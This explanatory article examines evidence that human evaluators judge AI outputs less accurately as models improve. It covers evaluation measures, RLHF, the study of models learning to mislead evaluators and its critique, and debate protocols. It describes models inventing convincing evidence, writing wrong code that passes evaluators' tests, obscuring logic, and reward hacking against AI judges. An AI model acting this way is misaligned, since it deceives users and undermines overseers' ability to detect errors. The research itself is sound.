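# Evidence that human evaluators become less accurate as AI outputs grow more sophisticated

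## What it means to judge an AI output correctly

In human evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, a person, called the evaluator, judges whether the system's output is correct. The output may be an answer to a question, a computer program, a mathematical proof or a piece of medical advice. Developers of language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, collect these judgements and train new models on them. Users rely on their own judgement when they decide whether to act on an answer. Laws and ethical guidelines around the world also call for human oversight of AI in high-risk uses. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that such oversight depends on people reliably detecting the system's errors.

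Many researchers suspect that evaluators become less accurate as AI outputs grow more sophisticated. Whether they are right depends partly on what "less accurate" means, because several common measures of accuracy can move in opposite directions.

### Where gold labels come from

Researchers score an evaluator by comparing the evaluator's verdict with a gold label, which is the best available verdict on whether an output is correct. The gold label usually comes from people who had more time, better tools or more knowledge than the evaluator.

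*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) determines correctness differently for each of its two tasks. The first task uses questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset, where three to five readers with no time limit settled the right answer to each question. The study's evaluators had three minutes. The second uses programming problems from the APPS dataset, which have an average of about 34 unit tests each. A unit test runs the program on one input and compares the result with the expected one, and a program counts as correct if it passes all the tests for its problem. Evaluators had ten minutes for this task and could write their own tests.

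Neither kind of label is certain. A program can pass 34 tests and fail on an input that nobody tried, and a panel of careful readers can share a misreading. In research-level work, a label may later turn out to be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI systems 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics and graded their answers against solutions from the physicists who had contributed the problems. Several answers by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were first marked wrong, but the physicists then found subtle errors in their own solutions. In every such case, the corrected solution showed that the model's answer was right.

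Mistakes of this sort are common in benchmarks, the fixed sets of problems with reference answers that researchers use to score models. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists re-examine 308 apparent model errors on six physics benchmarks. In 194 cases, the question or its reference answer was defective. In another 95, the automatic grader had rejected a correct answer. In one such case, the model gave a rope's tension as P/(3√6) and the reference solution gave the equivalent (√6/18)P. Only 19 errors were the model's own. For four of the six benchmarks, the physicists looked only at questions where the grader had marked every attempt by a strong model wrong. Those questions are more likely than others to have faulty labels, so the figures do not estimate how many labels are wrong overall.

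Easier material has the same problem. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, ran several models on samples from fifteen popular benchmarks and manually reviewed every question that at least one model got wrong. On most of the benchmarks, more than half of the apparent failures came from a bad question or a bad label. In one arithmetic problem, the reader had 14 bags of cookies and must say how many bags they have, but the labeled answer is 2. This method misses any wrong label that every model agrees with, so it gives only a lower bound on the number of faults.

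When a correct answer is mislabeled as wrong, a study of evaluators will mistakenly count anyone who accepts it as having been fooled.

### Measures of an evaluator

Once every output has a gold label, each verdict belongs to one of four groups: right outputs accepted, right outputs rejected, wrong outputs accepted, and wrong outputs rejected. The usual measures are ratios of the counts in these groups.

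- The **approval rate** is the share of all outputs that evaluators accept, whether or not they are correct.
- The **evaluation error rate** is the share of all outputs on which the evaluator's verdict differs from the gold label. Overall accuracy is one minus this rate.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator accepts.
- The **catch rate** is the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator rejects, or one minus the false positive rate.

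The approval rate alone doesn't measure accuracy, because it rises both when a model improves and when evaluators become more lenient. Wen and colleagues therefore report it alongside the share of outputs that are correct.

The catch rate is also flawed, because an evaluator who rejects everything catches every error without any skill. Psychologists address this with signal detection theory, which separates two things that a single rate combines. Langer and colleagues apply the theory to AI oversight and call the two sensitivity and response bias. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell right outputs from wrong ones. Response bias is how readily the person reports an error at a given level of evidence.

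In the simplest version of the theory, every output gives the evaluator an impression of how suspicious it looks. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. The evaluator sets a threshold and rejects whatever lies above it. Raising the threshold makes the evaluator readier to say yes: fewer right outputs get rejected, and more wrong ones get through. Sensitivity is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in units of their common spread. Its symbol is d′, and researchers compute it as

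d′ = z(catch rate) − z(share of right outputs rejected),

where z turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve. A d′ of zero means that the evaluator rejects right and wrong outputs equally often.

Evaluators of AI have particular reasons to lean towards judging an output correct. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, name two. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to signs that it is not. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, such as an evaluator's expectation that a model is highly competent. Evaluators can also lean towards judging an output wrong. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), who are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, point out in *Measuring the Human Contribution When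 AI Is Allowed* that a test which counts only caught errors rewards suspicion. Their test therefore includes true but surprising statements alongside the false ones and penalises needless corrections.

Authors use the same terms differently, which makes results easy to misread. Peh and colleagues call a caught error a "hit" and a needless correction a "false alarm". In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a study of people who receive recommendations from AI, a hit means accepting correct advice and a false alarm means accepting incorrect advice. That study's false alarm rate resembles the false positive rate above, but it covers only cases in which the person's first decision disagreed with the AI's.

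### A worked example

Suppose one evaluator checks 1,000 answers from each of two models. Model A gets 400 answers wrong. The evaluator catches 300 of them and wrongly rejects 60 of the 600 right ones. Model B gets 120 wrong. The evaluator catches 48 of those and wrongly rejects 88 of the 880 right ones.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 60% | 88% |
| Approval rate | 64% | 86.4% |
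| Overall accuracy of the evaluator | 84% | 84% |
| Evaluation error rate | 16% | 16% |
| Catch rate | 75% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 25% | 60% |
| Right answers wrongly rejected | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong answers among those accepted | 15.6% | 8.3% |
| Rejections that were justified | 83% | 35% |

Whether the evaluator has got worse depends on the measure. Overall accuracy is unchanged, but the catch rate has fallen steeply, whether because the remaining errors are subtler or because the evaluator has stopped expecting them. Yet a user who acts only on accepted answers is better off with Model B, since 72 of its 864 accepted answers are wrong, against 100 of 640 for Model A. That improvement comes entirely from the model. The evaluator's rejections have lost most of their value, because nearly two out of three answers rejected from Model B are right.

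Signal detection theory separates a loss of sensitivity from an increase in leniency. The evaluator rejects 10% of right answers in both cases, so the lower catch rate reflects a loss of sensitivity rather than general leniency. By the formula above, d′ drops from about 1.96 to about 1.03. If the evaluator had kept the original sensitivity and only become more lenient until the catch rate reached 40%, the share of right answers rejected would have fallen to about 1.4%, and overall accuracy on Model B would have risen to nearly 92%. Since either change could produce a 40% catch rate, the verdicts on right answers are needed to determine which one occurred.

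Recchia and colleagues argue that researchers should compare any method of oversight with simply deferring to the model. Someone who accepted every answer from Model A would be right 60% of the time, 24 percentage points less often than the evaluator. Someone who accepted every answer from Model B would be right 88% of the time, four points more often than the evaluator. Checking Model B's answers still lowers the share of wrong answers among those accepted from 12% to 8.3%, but the evaluator also rejects 88 correct ones. That may be worthwhile where accepting a wrong answer does far more damage than losing a correct one.

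Faulty gold labels distort measured catch rates more as models improve. Suppose the labels mark 5% of the right answers as wrong, and the evaluator still accepts nine in ten of these. Model A now appears to have 430 wrong answers and Model B 164, and the measured catch rates are about 70% and 32%. Mislabelled right answers make up 7% of Model A's apparent errors and 27% of Model B's. Part of an apparent decline in evaluators' accuracy can therefore come from faulty labels, so a study of very capable models needs better labels than a study of weak ones.

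### Approval as a training signal

The catch rate matters most to developers who train on the verdicts, because every wrong answer that gets past the evaluator becomes an example of what to produce. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's instructions. They then collect human preferences, typically by asking people which of two responses to the same prompt is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, they have the language model generate responses, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers use a reward model because constant human rating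 would cost too much, as the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. Training therefore directly raises the reward model's scores, rather than people's ratings or the correctness of the outputs, and Wen and colleagues note that the reward model inherits the weaknesses of the human ratings behind it. Lambert also describes a newer method used at this stage of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics and programming, where an automatic check can replace a person's approval.

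### Three versions of the claim

The claim that evaluators get worse as AI outputs grow more sophisticated can mean three things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the other two.

Taken literally, the claim that evaluators become less accurate as AI outputs grow more sophisticated is about answers. Model sophistication means how capable a model is and how polished its output is, regardless of how hard the task is. To test this version of the claim, researchers would have a weaker and a stronger model attempt the same tasks and compare how accurately evaluators judge each model's work. If evaluators are less accurate on the stronger model's work, then progress in AI makes checking harder even on subjects they know well.

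People also give harder tasks to better models, and this alone may make evaluators less accurate. Task difficulty is how hard a task is for people, whichever model attempts it. Someone who cannot follow a proof in number theory would have the same trouble if a human mathematician had written it. Harder tasks also tend to need more verification effort, which is the time, tools and work an evaluator spends checking one output. Ten minutes may be enough to check a short program but far too little for a large one. Researchers can test for these effects by keeping the model the same and varying the tasks or the time allowed.

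The claim can also be about training. If developers reward whatever evaluators approve of, a model may learn to produce features that win approval but have nothing to do with correctness, such as a confident tone or evidence that looks good at a glance. Wen and colleagues designed their study to test this possibility. They had evaluators judge a model's answers before and after RLHF, and computed the false positive rate only over questions that the model got wrong both times, so that the two rates cover the same questions. If this version of the claim is true, developers could respond by changing what the training rewards, but that would not help an evaluator who lacks the knowledge or skill to judge the answers.

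## Why evaluators might get worse as outputs improve

There are four main reasons to expect evaluators to become less accurate as models improve. The remaining errors may be the hardest to see. Training may reward outputs for looking correct. Answers may go beyond what the evaluator knows. People may stop checking a model that is usually right. Each argument depends on premises that can fail.

### Obvious errors disappear first

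Some errors are easier to spot than others. If the easy ones disappear first as a model improves, evaluators catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, even though they are as skilled as before and no individual error has become harder to spot.

The worked example above shows how large this selection effect can be. Suppose 300 of Model A's 400 errors are obvious and 100 are subtle, while 20 of Model B's 120 errors are obvious and 100 are subtle. The evaluator catches 90% of obvious errors and 30% of subtle ones, whichever model made them.

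| Errors caught | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 270 of 300 | 18 of 20 |
| Subtle | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| All | 300 of 400 (75%) | 48 of 120 (40%) |

The lower catch rate does no harm here, because the evaluator misses 70 subtle errors in both cases and the number of obvious errors missed drops from 30 to 2. Selection also cannot push the catch rate below 30% unless the subtle errors become harder to see.

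The argument fails if both kinds of error disappear at the same pace. Model B would then have 90 obvious errors and 30 subtle ones, and the evaluator would still catch 75% of all errors. But there are reasons to expect obvious errors to disappear faster. Developers fix the problems they notice, and more capable models contradict themselves less.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models check one another's solutions and found that stronger models' errors were harder to catch. To compare the models fairly, they calculated catch rates only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models made more surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger models might miss a case early on and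 then reason consistently from that mistake. Because the checkers were AI models, the study is better evidence about how errors change than about how people respond to them.

### Training rewards what looks correct

Selection leaves the subtle errors as they were. Training on human approval could make them more convincing. Wen and colleagues explain how by distinguishing three quantities, each of which they call a reward:

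- **True correctness** is what developers want. Establishing it usually takes experts with no time limit, which costs too much for large-scale training.
- **The human rating** is the verdict of an individual evaluator with limited time.
- **The training reward** is an automatic substitute for the human rating, usually the score from a reward model.

Training on the last of these can mislead evaluators through the following steps:

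1. Human ratings depart from correctness in predictable ways. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people overlooked subtle errors and approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long.
2. The reward model learns from these ratings, so it also gives such answers higher scores.
3. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, whether they earned their scores by being correct or by being assertive.
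4. The same features sway human evaluators, who now approve more outputs, including wrong ones.

Evaluators' approval may be a fairly good sign of correctness among ordinary outputs but a poor one among outputs that training has selected for approval. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

The last step does not always follow, because a model can exploit a flaw in the training reward that no person shares. Wen and colleagues mention a summarising model that scored highly on an automatic measure with barely readable summaries, which any human reader would reject. To mislead people, a model has to find a weakness they share with the training reward, without seeing their ratings during training.

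Above all, correctness must be hard to learn or poorly rewarded. Suppose a reward model gives 70 points for a right answer, 30 for a wrong one, and 20 more for a quotation that seems to support the answer. If the model being trained sometimes answers correctly, it gains 40 points when it does, and training will teach it to be right more often. On a question it never gets right, its best-scoring responses are the ones with quotations, so training can teach it only to add quotations. If a quotation were worth 50 points, a wrong answer with one would score 80, more than a right answer without one, and training could make the model less accurate.

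If this account is right, changing the reward should reduce the problem. Wen and colleagues' main experiment tests the argument on human evaluators, but they also trained models that were rewarded for true correctness. Wrong answers from those models misled people far less often.

### Evaluators may not know enough

Even if a model is under no pressure to look correct, its answers may require knowledge that the people checking them lack. Someone who could not have written a proof may not know when one of its theorems applies, and so may not notice if the proof misuses it.

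The usual objection is that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but a computer can check a proposed pair in a split second.

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, a defence of OpenAI's safety plans at the time, Leike argues that in many fields evaluating work is easier than producing it. Sports fans can tell who is winning without being able to play well. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, takes over 1,000 hours by his estimate, while reviewing it takes about 12. Yet separate committees reach the same decision on 77% of papers. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of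 papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and committees can agree and both be wrong.

Factorisation is also unusually easy to check, because multiplying the two numbers shows whether the answer is right. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, counts a website like Instagram among the things that are much easier to check than to make, since people can quickly see whether it works. But using a website does not reveal whether it leaks passwords. To show that a program is sound, an evaluator must rule out every possible fault, which is harder than finding the single failure that would show it is faulty.

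Leike accepts that there are exceptions, especially when someone has designed an output to deceive. One of his examples is a malicious AI system that plants a hidden weakness in another model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who did not know this was possible would miss it.

Experiments with AI models suggest that a model that can't produce a correct answer can still recognize one, but less accurately. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in answers to difficult queries and had a small model revise each answer with and without feedback. A larger model then compared pairs of revisions in which only the one made with feedback had fixed the error. It chose the corrected revision 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error without feedback, and 72.2% of the time when it needed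 feedback to fix it.

Lack of knowledge can also lead a checker to reject correct work. The models in Zhou and colleagues' study often solved the problem themselves and compared their solution with the one they were checking. Their own solutions were wrong more often on harder problems. In the hard set, the model's own solution was wrong in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a correct one.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) provides only weak evidence that checking a solution is easier than producing one. Three models graded the individual steps of their own solutions to open-ended mathematics problems, and each generally graded a larger share of steps correctly than it had got right when solving. If a model had accepted every step, its grading accuracy would have equalled the share of steps it got right, so the result shows only that the models did better than blind acceptance.

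### Long arguments with a hidden flaw

A second AI could help an evaluator find flaws. In debate, a method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI models defend opposing answers before a human judge. In one common form, the first debater breaks its case into smaller claims and the second picks one to dispute. They repeat this until the disputed claim is simple enough for the judge to check. If the second debater can always find the flaw, the judge can reach the right verdict on an argument too long to read.

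In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with human debaters and judges and found that it often fails. A dishonest debater could build an argument with a fatal error that the honest debater knew was there but could not locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but does not reveal its factors. A dishonest debater who says that it has no prime factors can split this into two claims, that it has none below some number X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows at least one claim is false, but anyone who could reliably say which would be able to factor the number. The dishonest debater can keep splitting the claims, and almost every small claim the judge checks will be true.

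A long, correct argument can look much like an obfuscated one to the judge, because in both cases one debater says that the argument is sound and the other says that it contains an error but cannot point to it. Barnes and Christiano accepted that a judge could learn to distrust the factoring argument, but they were more concerned that they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying, and that these were hard to tell from honest ones.

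Checking at random does not help much when there is only one flaw. A judge who checks 20 steps out of 1,000 has a 2% chance of finding it. But some tasks allow a test that can expose a flaw wherever it is. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) discusses one for checking the product of two matrices (grids of numbers). The checker multiplies both the original matrices and the claimed product by a random list of zeros and ones, then compares the results. If the product is wrong anywhere, the results differ at least half the time, so the chance that five tests all miss the error is at most 1 in 32. People who do such tests by hand can make mistakes, and as Zhang and colleagues point out, every extra check is another chance to reject a true claim.

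*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the second debater no longer has to find the flaw. The first debater, the prover, breaks the case into claims. The second, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true. The prover must then choose a claim and say whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. Suppose that one of ten claims is false and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. A dishonest prover gains little from a flaw it cannot locate itself, because it has no better information with which to dispute any of these probabilities.

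The drawback is that an honest prover needs an argument that can withstand small errors in the estimates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, when each claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong as a result. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the conclusion that most studies do so has a ρ of 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. A proof in which all 100 steps must hold has a ρ of 100, since a 1% chance of error in each step could make the conclusion certain to be wrong. The first version of the paper defined stability differently, which led to an error in its main theorem that the 2026 revision corrects.

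In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary of the first version, Barnes praised the mathematics but said the method did not solve her original examples. The difficulty had always been accepting honest arguments of this fragile kind while rejecting dishonest ones. A method that rejects both is safe, but the evaluator still cannot use the honest argument.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows that this limit is hard to escape. In the paper's simpler method, the second debater either shows that an argument is too fragile or picks a claim at random to examine. If the first debater says that two-thirds of studies support a conclusion when most do not, at least a quarter of the supposedly favourable studies must be misreported, so a few random picks will probably expose the lie. If the first debater says that 50 out of 99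 do, a single misreported study could reverse the majority, and the second debater may have to check all 50. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's verdicts but no information about how they reach them.

Training may not produce honesty even where honesty is the best strategy in theory. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models, with about a billion parameters each, to play prover and estimator. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play. Much larger models might do better, but *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which reports benefits from debate training with an AI judge, still describes debaters exploiting the judge by default unless developers restrict them.

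### A good record makes people check less

People may also miss errors they are able to find, because they have stopped looking. Automation bias should make this more common as a model's record improves.

Some of this reduced checking is reasonable. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and an accepted error takes an hour to repair. With the catch rates in the worked example, checking an answer from Model A saves 18 minutes of repairs on average, while checking one from Model B saves about three. Someone who checks only Model A's answers is using their time well. Checking less becomes a bias when the stakes justify more checking, for example when people accept a drug dose without checking it because the model's last hundred emails were fine.

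Evaluators who expect few errors can catch a smaller share of them, even when they look just as carefully. In signal detection theory, an evaluator who wants to be right as often as possible should require stronger evidence to reject an answer when errors are rare. An evaluator with the sensitivity measured on Model A (d′ = 1.96) who set the best threshold for each model would catch about 78% of Model A's errors but only 49% of Model B's. The same evaluator would wrongly reject 12% of Model A's correct answers and 2% of Model B's, and would be more accurate overall on Model B.

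Errors that nobody notices don't damage a model's reputation, so its record looks better when people check less. Its mistakes therefore may not make people careful again.

There is some evidence that inattention is part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, which found that making people think for themselves before they accept an AI's advice, called "cognitive forcing", reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did. If people lacked only knowledge, prompting them to think probably would not help.

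### How to tell the explanations apart

All four explanations predict a lower catch rate, so telling them apart requires other measurements, such as the share of right answers that evaluators reject. Selection gives no reason for this share to change. Trust should lower it, and so should training on approval if the features that make wrong answers convincing also appear in right ones. A lack of knowledge can raise it, as it did for Zhou and colleagues' checkers on hard problems.

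Researchers can test whether trust makes evaluators less accurate by showing people the same outputs and changing only what they are told about the model's record. If people accept more errors when told the model has a better record, the outputs and their own knowledge can't be the reason. To test whether a lack of knowledge makes evaluators less accurate, researchers can give the same outputs to people with different levels of expertise. If it does, those who could have done the task themselves should lose less accuracy as the outputs become more advanced.

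If the optimisation argument is right, then of two equally capable models, the one trained on approval should be more convincing when it is wrong. The selection argument implies that evaluators will catch the same share of each kind of error as before, even while their overall catch rate falls. To test this, researchers need to classify errors as obvious or subtle without looking at whether the evaluators caught them. Otherwise, they would label the missed errors subtle, and the results would always appear to support selection.

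## Does training on human approval make wrong answers more convincing?

In a study presented at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), Wen and colleagues asked people to judge a model's outputs from before and after RLHF. They were looking for "unintended sophistry", in which a model becomes better at convincing people of wrong answers although nobody trained it to mislead. Earlier researchers had mostly made misleading models on purpose, for instance by telling a model to deceive or by training it to write flawed code whenever a certain trigger appeared. Researchers can use such models to study what deception can look like, but not to find out whether ordinary training leads to it.

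### The experiment

Each QuALITY question concerns a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Wen and colleagues cut the four possible answers down to the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. For each APPS problem, the model had to write a Python program. Llama-2-7B did the reading task and DeepSeek-Coder-7B did the programming task. Each has about 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The models first learned to imitate good examples and then went through reinforcement learning.

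Each of the three training set-ups had its own reward. For reading, the task-specific reward model learned to predict verdicts that an earlier study had collected from people judging arguments about QuALITY questions. The general reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two chatbots' responses.

No large collection of human verdicts existed for programming, so Wen and colleagues built a substitute. In a pilot study, their evaluators mostly checked programs by running a few simple tests, 2.4 on average. The training therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest unit tests for its problem. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). Passing the full set of tests correlated less strongly with the verdicts (0.49).

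The reading evaluators were 35 native English speakers hired through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. A training round had removed careless and inaccurate evaluators from initial groups of 45 and 20. Readers had three minutes with the passage, and programmers had ten minutes to run whatever tests they liked. Evaluators did not know which version of the model had produced an output, and they earned more money for correct verdicts. They gave their confidence on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%, and only answers above 50% counted as acceptance, so "I'm not sure" counted as a rejection.

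The sample had 250 questions per task. By design, both versions got roughly 100 of these wrong, and the false positive rate is calculated only on those. This restriction does not hold the mistakes constant, since two wrong programs for the same problem can have quite different bugs.

### What happened to the verdicts

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
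| Change in approval rate | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluation error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. With the general reward, it fell by 1.8 points. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

In the same figures, the share of all outputs that are wrong but accepted equals half of (approval rate + evaluation error rate − share correct). For the general reward, this share rose by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8)/2 = 9.3 points, so wrong answers account for nearly all of the 9.4-point rise in approval. If correctness in the programming task stayed level, wrong programs account for the whole rise there too. If correctness also stayed level with the task-specific reward, accepted wrong answers rose by about 11 points and accepted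 right answers fell by about 5. Evaluators who had only become more lenient would have accepted more right answers as well, so these evaluators had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators in the reading task with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward, and 90% in programming, so a few gullible recruits could not have produced the result. The statistical evidence is weaker for programming (p = 0.049, against 0.003 for each reading set-up), as expected with ten people.

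The evaluators also tried about as hard when checking the trained model's work. Readers used their full three minutes for both versions. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests. This counts against the idea that people checked less because they trusted the model more, although longer time limits might have let them catch more errors.

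### How the wrong answers persuaded people

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version did so more convincingly. Asked what redirecting funds towards open-access journals would do, both wrongly answered that publishers would have more money. The original version argued vaguely that publishers could invest what they earned. The trained version produced a long quotation with precise sums, including a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. That gain has nothing to do with publishers' income, but an evaluator cited the statistics as proof that the answer was right.

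The trained model also contradicted itself less. Before training, it might begin by defending answer A and finish by defending B, so evaluators could tell something was wrong. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were usually consistent, and any faulty causal reasoning in them was harder to spot. Sometimes the quotations were genuine but selective, so checking them against the passage did not reveal the error.

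In programming, the trained model's wrong programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote. One problem concerned a driver whose winter tyres last for k days. The trained model's program counted the days below freezing, divided by k and rounded up, ignoring how the cold days were spread over the winter. It passed all three of the evaluator's tests but only 44.7% of the benchmark's. The earlier version's program failed the evaluator's first test.

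The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job) and more tangled branching. For one problem, the earlier version put its main rule in a short function called "check", where evaluators could easily find the mistake. The trained version used nested loops, and evaluators gave up on following the logic and relied on tests. It passed those tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version.

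Wen and colleagues trained control models on true correctness, rewarding them only for the right answer in reading and only for passing all the tests in programming. Evaluators judged 160 of the 250 questions again. This time correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than before.

The programming half of this control is more informative than the reading half. In programming, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. In the reading task, the reward didn't encourage good explanations, so the arguments stayed unconvincing and people often chose "I'm not sure". The false positive rate there was therefore lower partly because the arguments were bad, rather than because mistakes were easier to see.

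### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR blog track, 2026). They had meant to build on the work, but noticed that their trained reading models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B for 88.5% of questions.

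The explanation was in the code, which gave neither reward model the story. Each scored an argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself, so it could reward an answer for sounding right but could not check it. The model being trained received only about the first 482 tokens of each story. Chandna and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 88.6% of the shortened stories in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set did not contain enough to settle the question. An appendix table in the original paper shows that the reward models' inputs did not include the story, but the paper does not explain why.

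In the points example above, a model that never got a question right could learn only to add persuasive quotations. With the shortened stories, the reading model was in that position for most of its questions.

Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern for the general reward, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, which meant replacing Llama-2-7B with the newer Llama-3.1-8B because the older model could not process texts that long. They also had the model reason before it answered, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. With these changes, accuracy rose along with the reward, from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

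In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but took the full stories away again. Accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the story explains most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as it had in the original, so either the new model or the new instructions had prevented the decline. It is unknown which, because each run needed eight high-end processors for about three days and the team could not test every change separately.

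They re-ran only one of the three set-ups, and no people judged the new outputs. The lack of human judges is the more serious gap, because Wen and colleagues' main finding was that evaluators accepted more of the model's wrong answers. A model that is right 72% of the time still gives many wrong answers, and nobody measured whether these had become more convincing. The re-run shows that a properly informed model learns to be right much more often, but not that its remaining errors are easy to catch.

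### What survives of the original result

Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately. People with little time can't check a long article either, they argued, so a reward model without the article imitates them, and earlier research on scalable oversight had also kept the text from judges. They added that cutting long inputs is common in widely used training software, even if the largest AI companies have the resources to avoid it. They said that they had never prompted the model to deceive people, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception, and that behaviour can be more or less intentional.

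The reply is only partly convincing. The study's evaluators could read the passage, though only for three minutes, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for. In the earlier research, judges without the text had other help, such as a tool that confirmed whether quotations were genuine. Evaluators' lack of time also doesn't justify withholding most of the story from the model being trained. A better defence is that this happens in practice, though that defence applies more to badly equipped training than to RLHF in general.

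On the reading task, the human measurements are sound but describe an unusual case. The model mostly couldn't know the answer, and the judge that rewarded it couldn't check it. The model learned to invent evidence, which fooled people who had the text in front of them. The experiment gives little evidence about a model that has the text and could learn to read it. "Unintended" is a fair description given what the researchers were trying to do, but the paper's description of its method as "a standard RLHF pipeline" is much harder to defend.

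The programming result holds up better. Passing two easy tests is some evidence that a program is correct, and honest solutions could earn the reward. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. The result's weaknesses are that it relied on ten evaluators and that the reward was a pair of tests chosen to resemble human checking, so it shows the effect of training on a weak check that people also use.

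Weak checks do not always have this effect. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models on the same 250 problems with two different rewards. One used the benchmark's original tests, about three per problem, and the other used about a hundred generated tests per problem. In the main model, the weak tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points, and nearly half of the wrongly rewarded programs contained real bugs (most of the others reflected conflicts between the two sets of tests). But such programs did not become more common during training, and the untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. On new problems, the models trained on the weak tests scored only 0.2 points lower than those trained on the larger set.

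Zhang concludes that training favoured mistakes the models were already making and did not teach them new tricks. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and the problems were short, so larger models on harder problems might behave differently. The study also had no human evaluators. Even without new tricks, people could have mistaken wrong programs for correct ones more often after training, because training that removes programs that fail simple tests would produce the selection effect described earlier.

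### When the model could have learned the right answer

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* used a stronger model and showed the judge the whole problem and the whole written solution. In the baseline runs, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker Gemini model judged whether each solution was correct. Accuracy rose from a little under 67% to a peak of about 73%, then fell. Meanwhile, the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts tracked correctness less and less.

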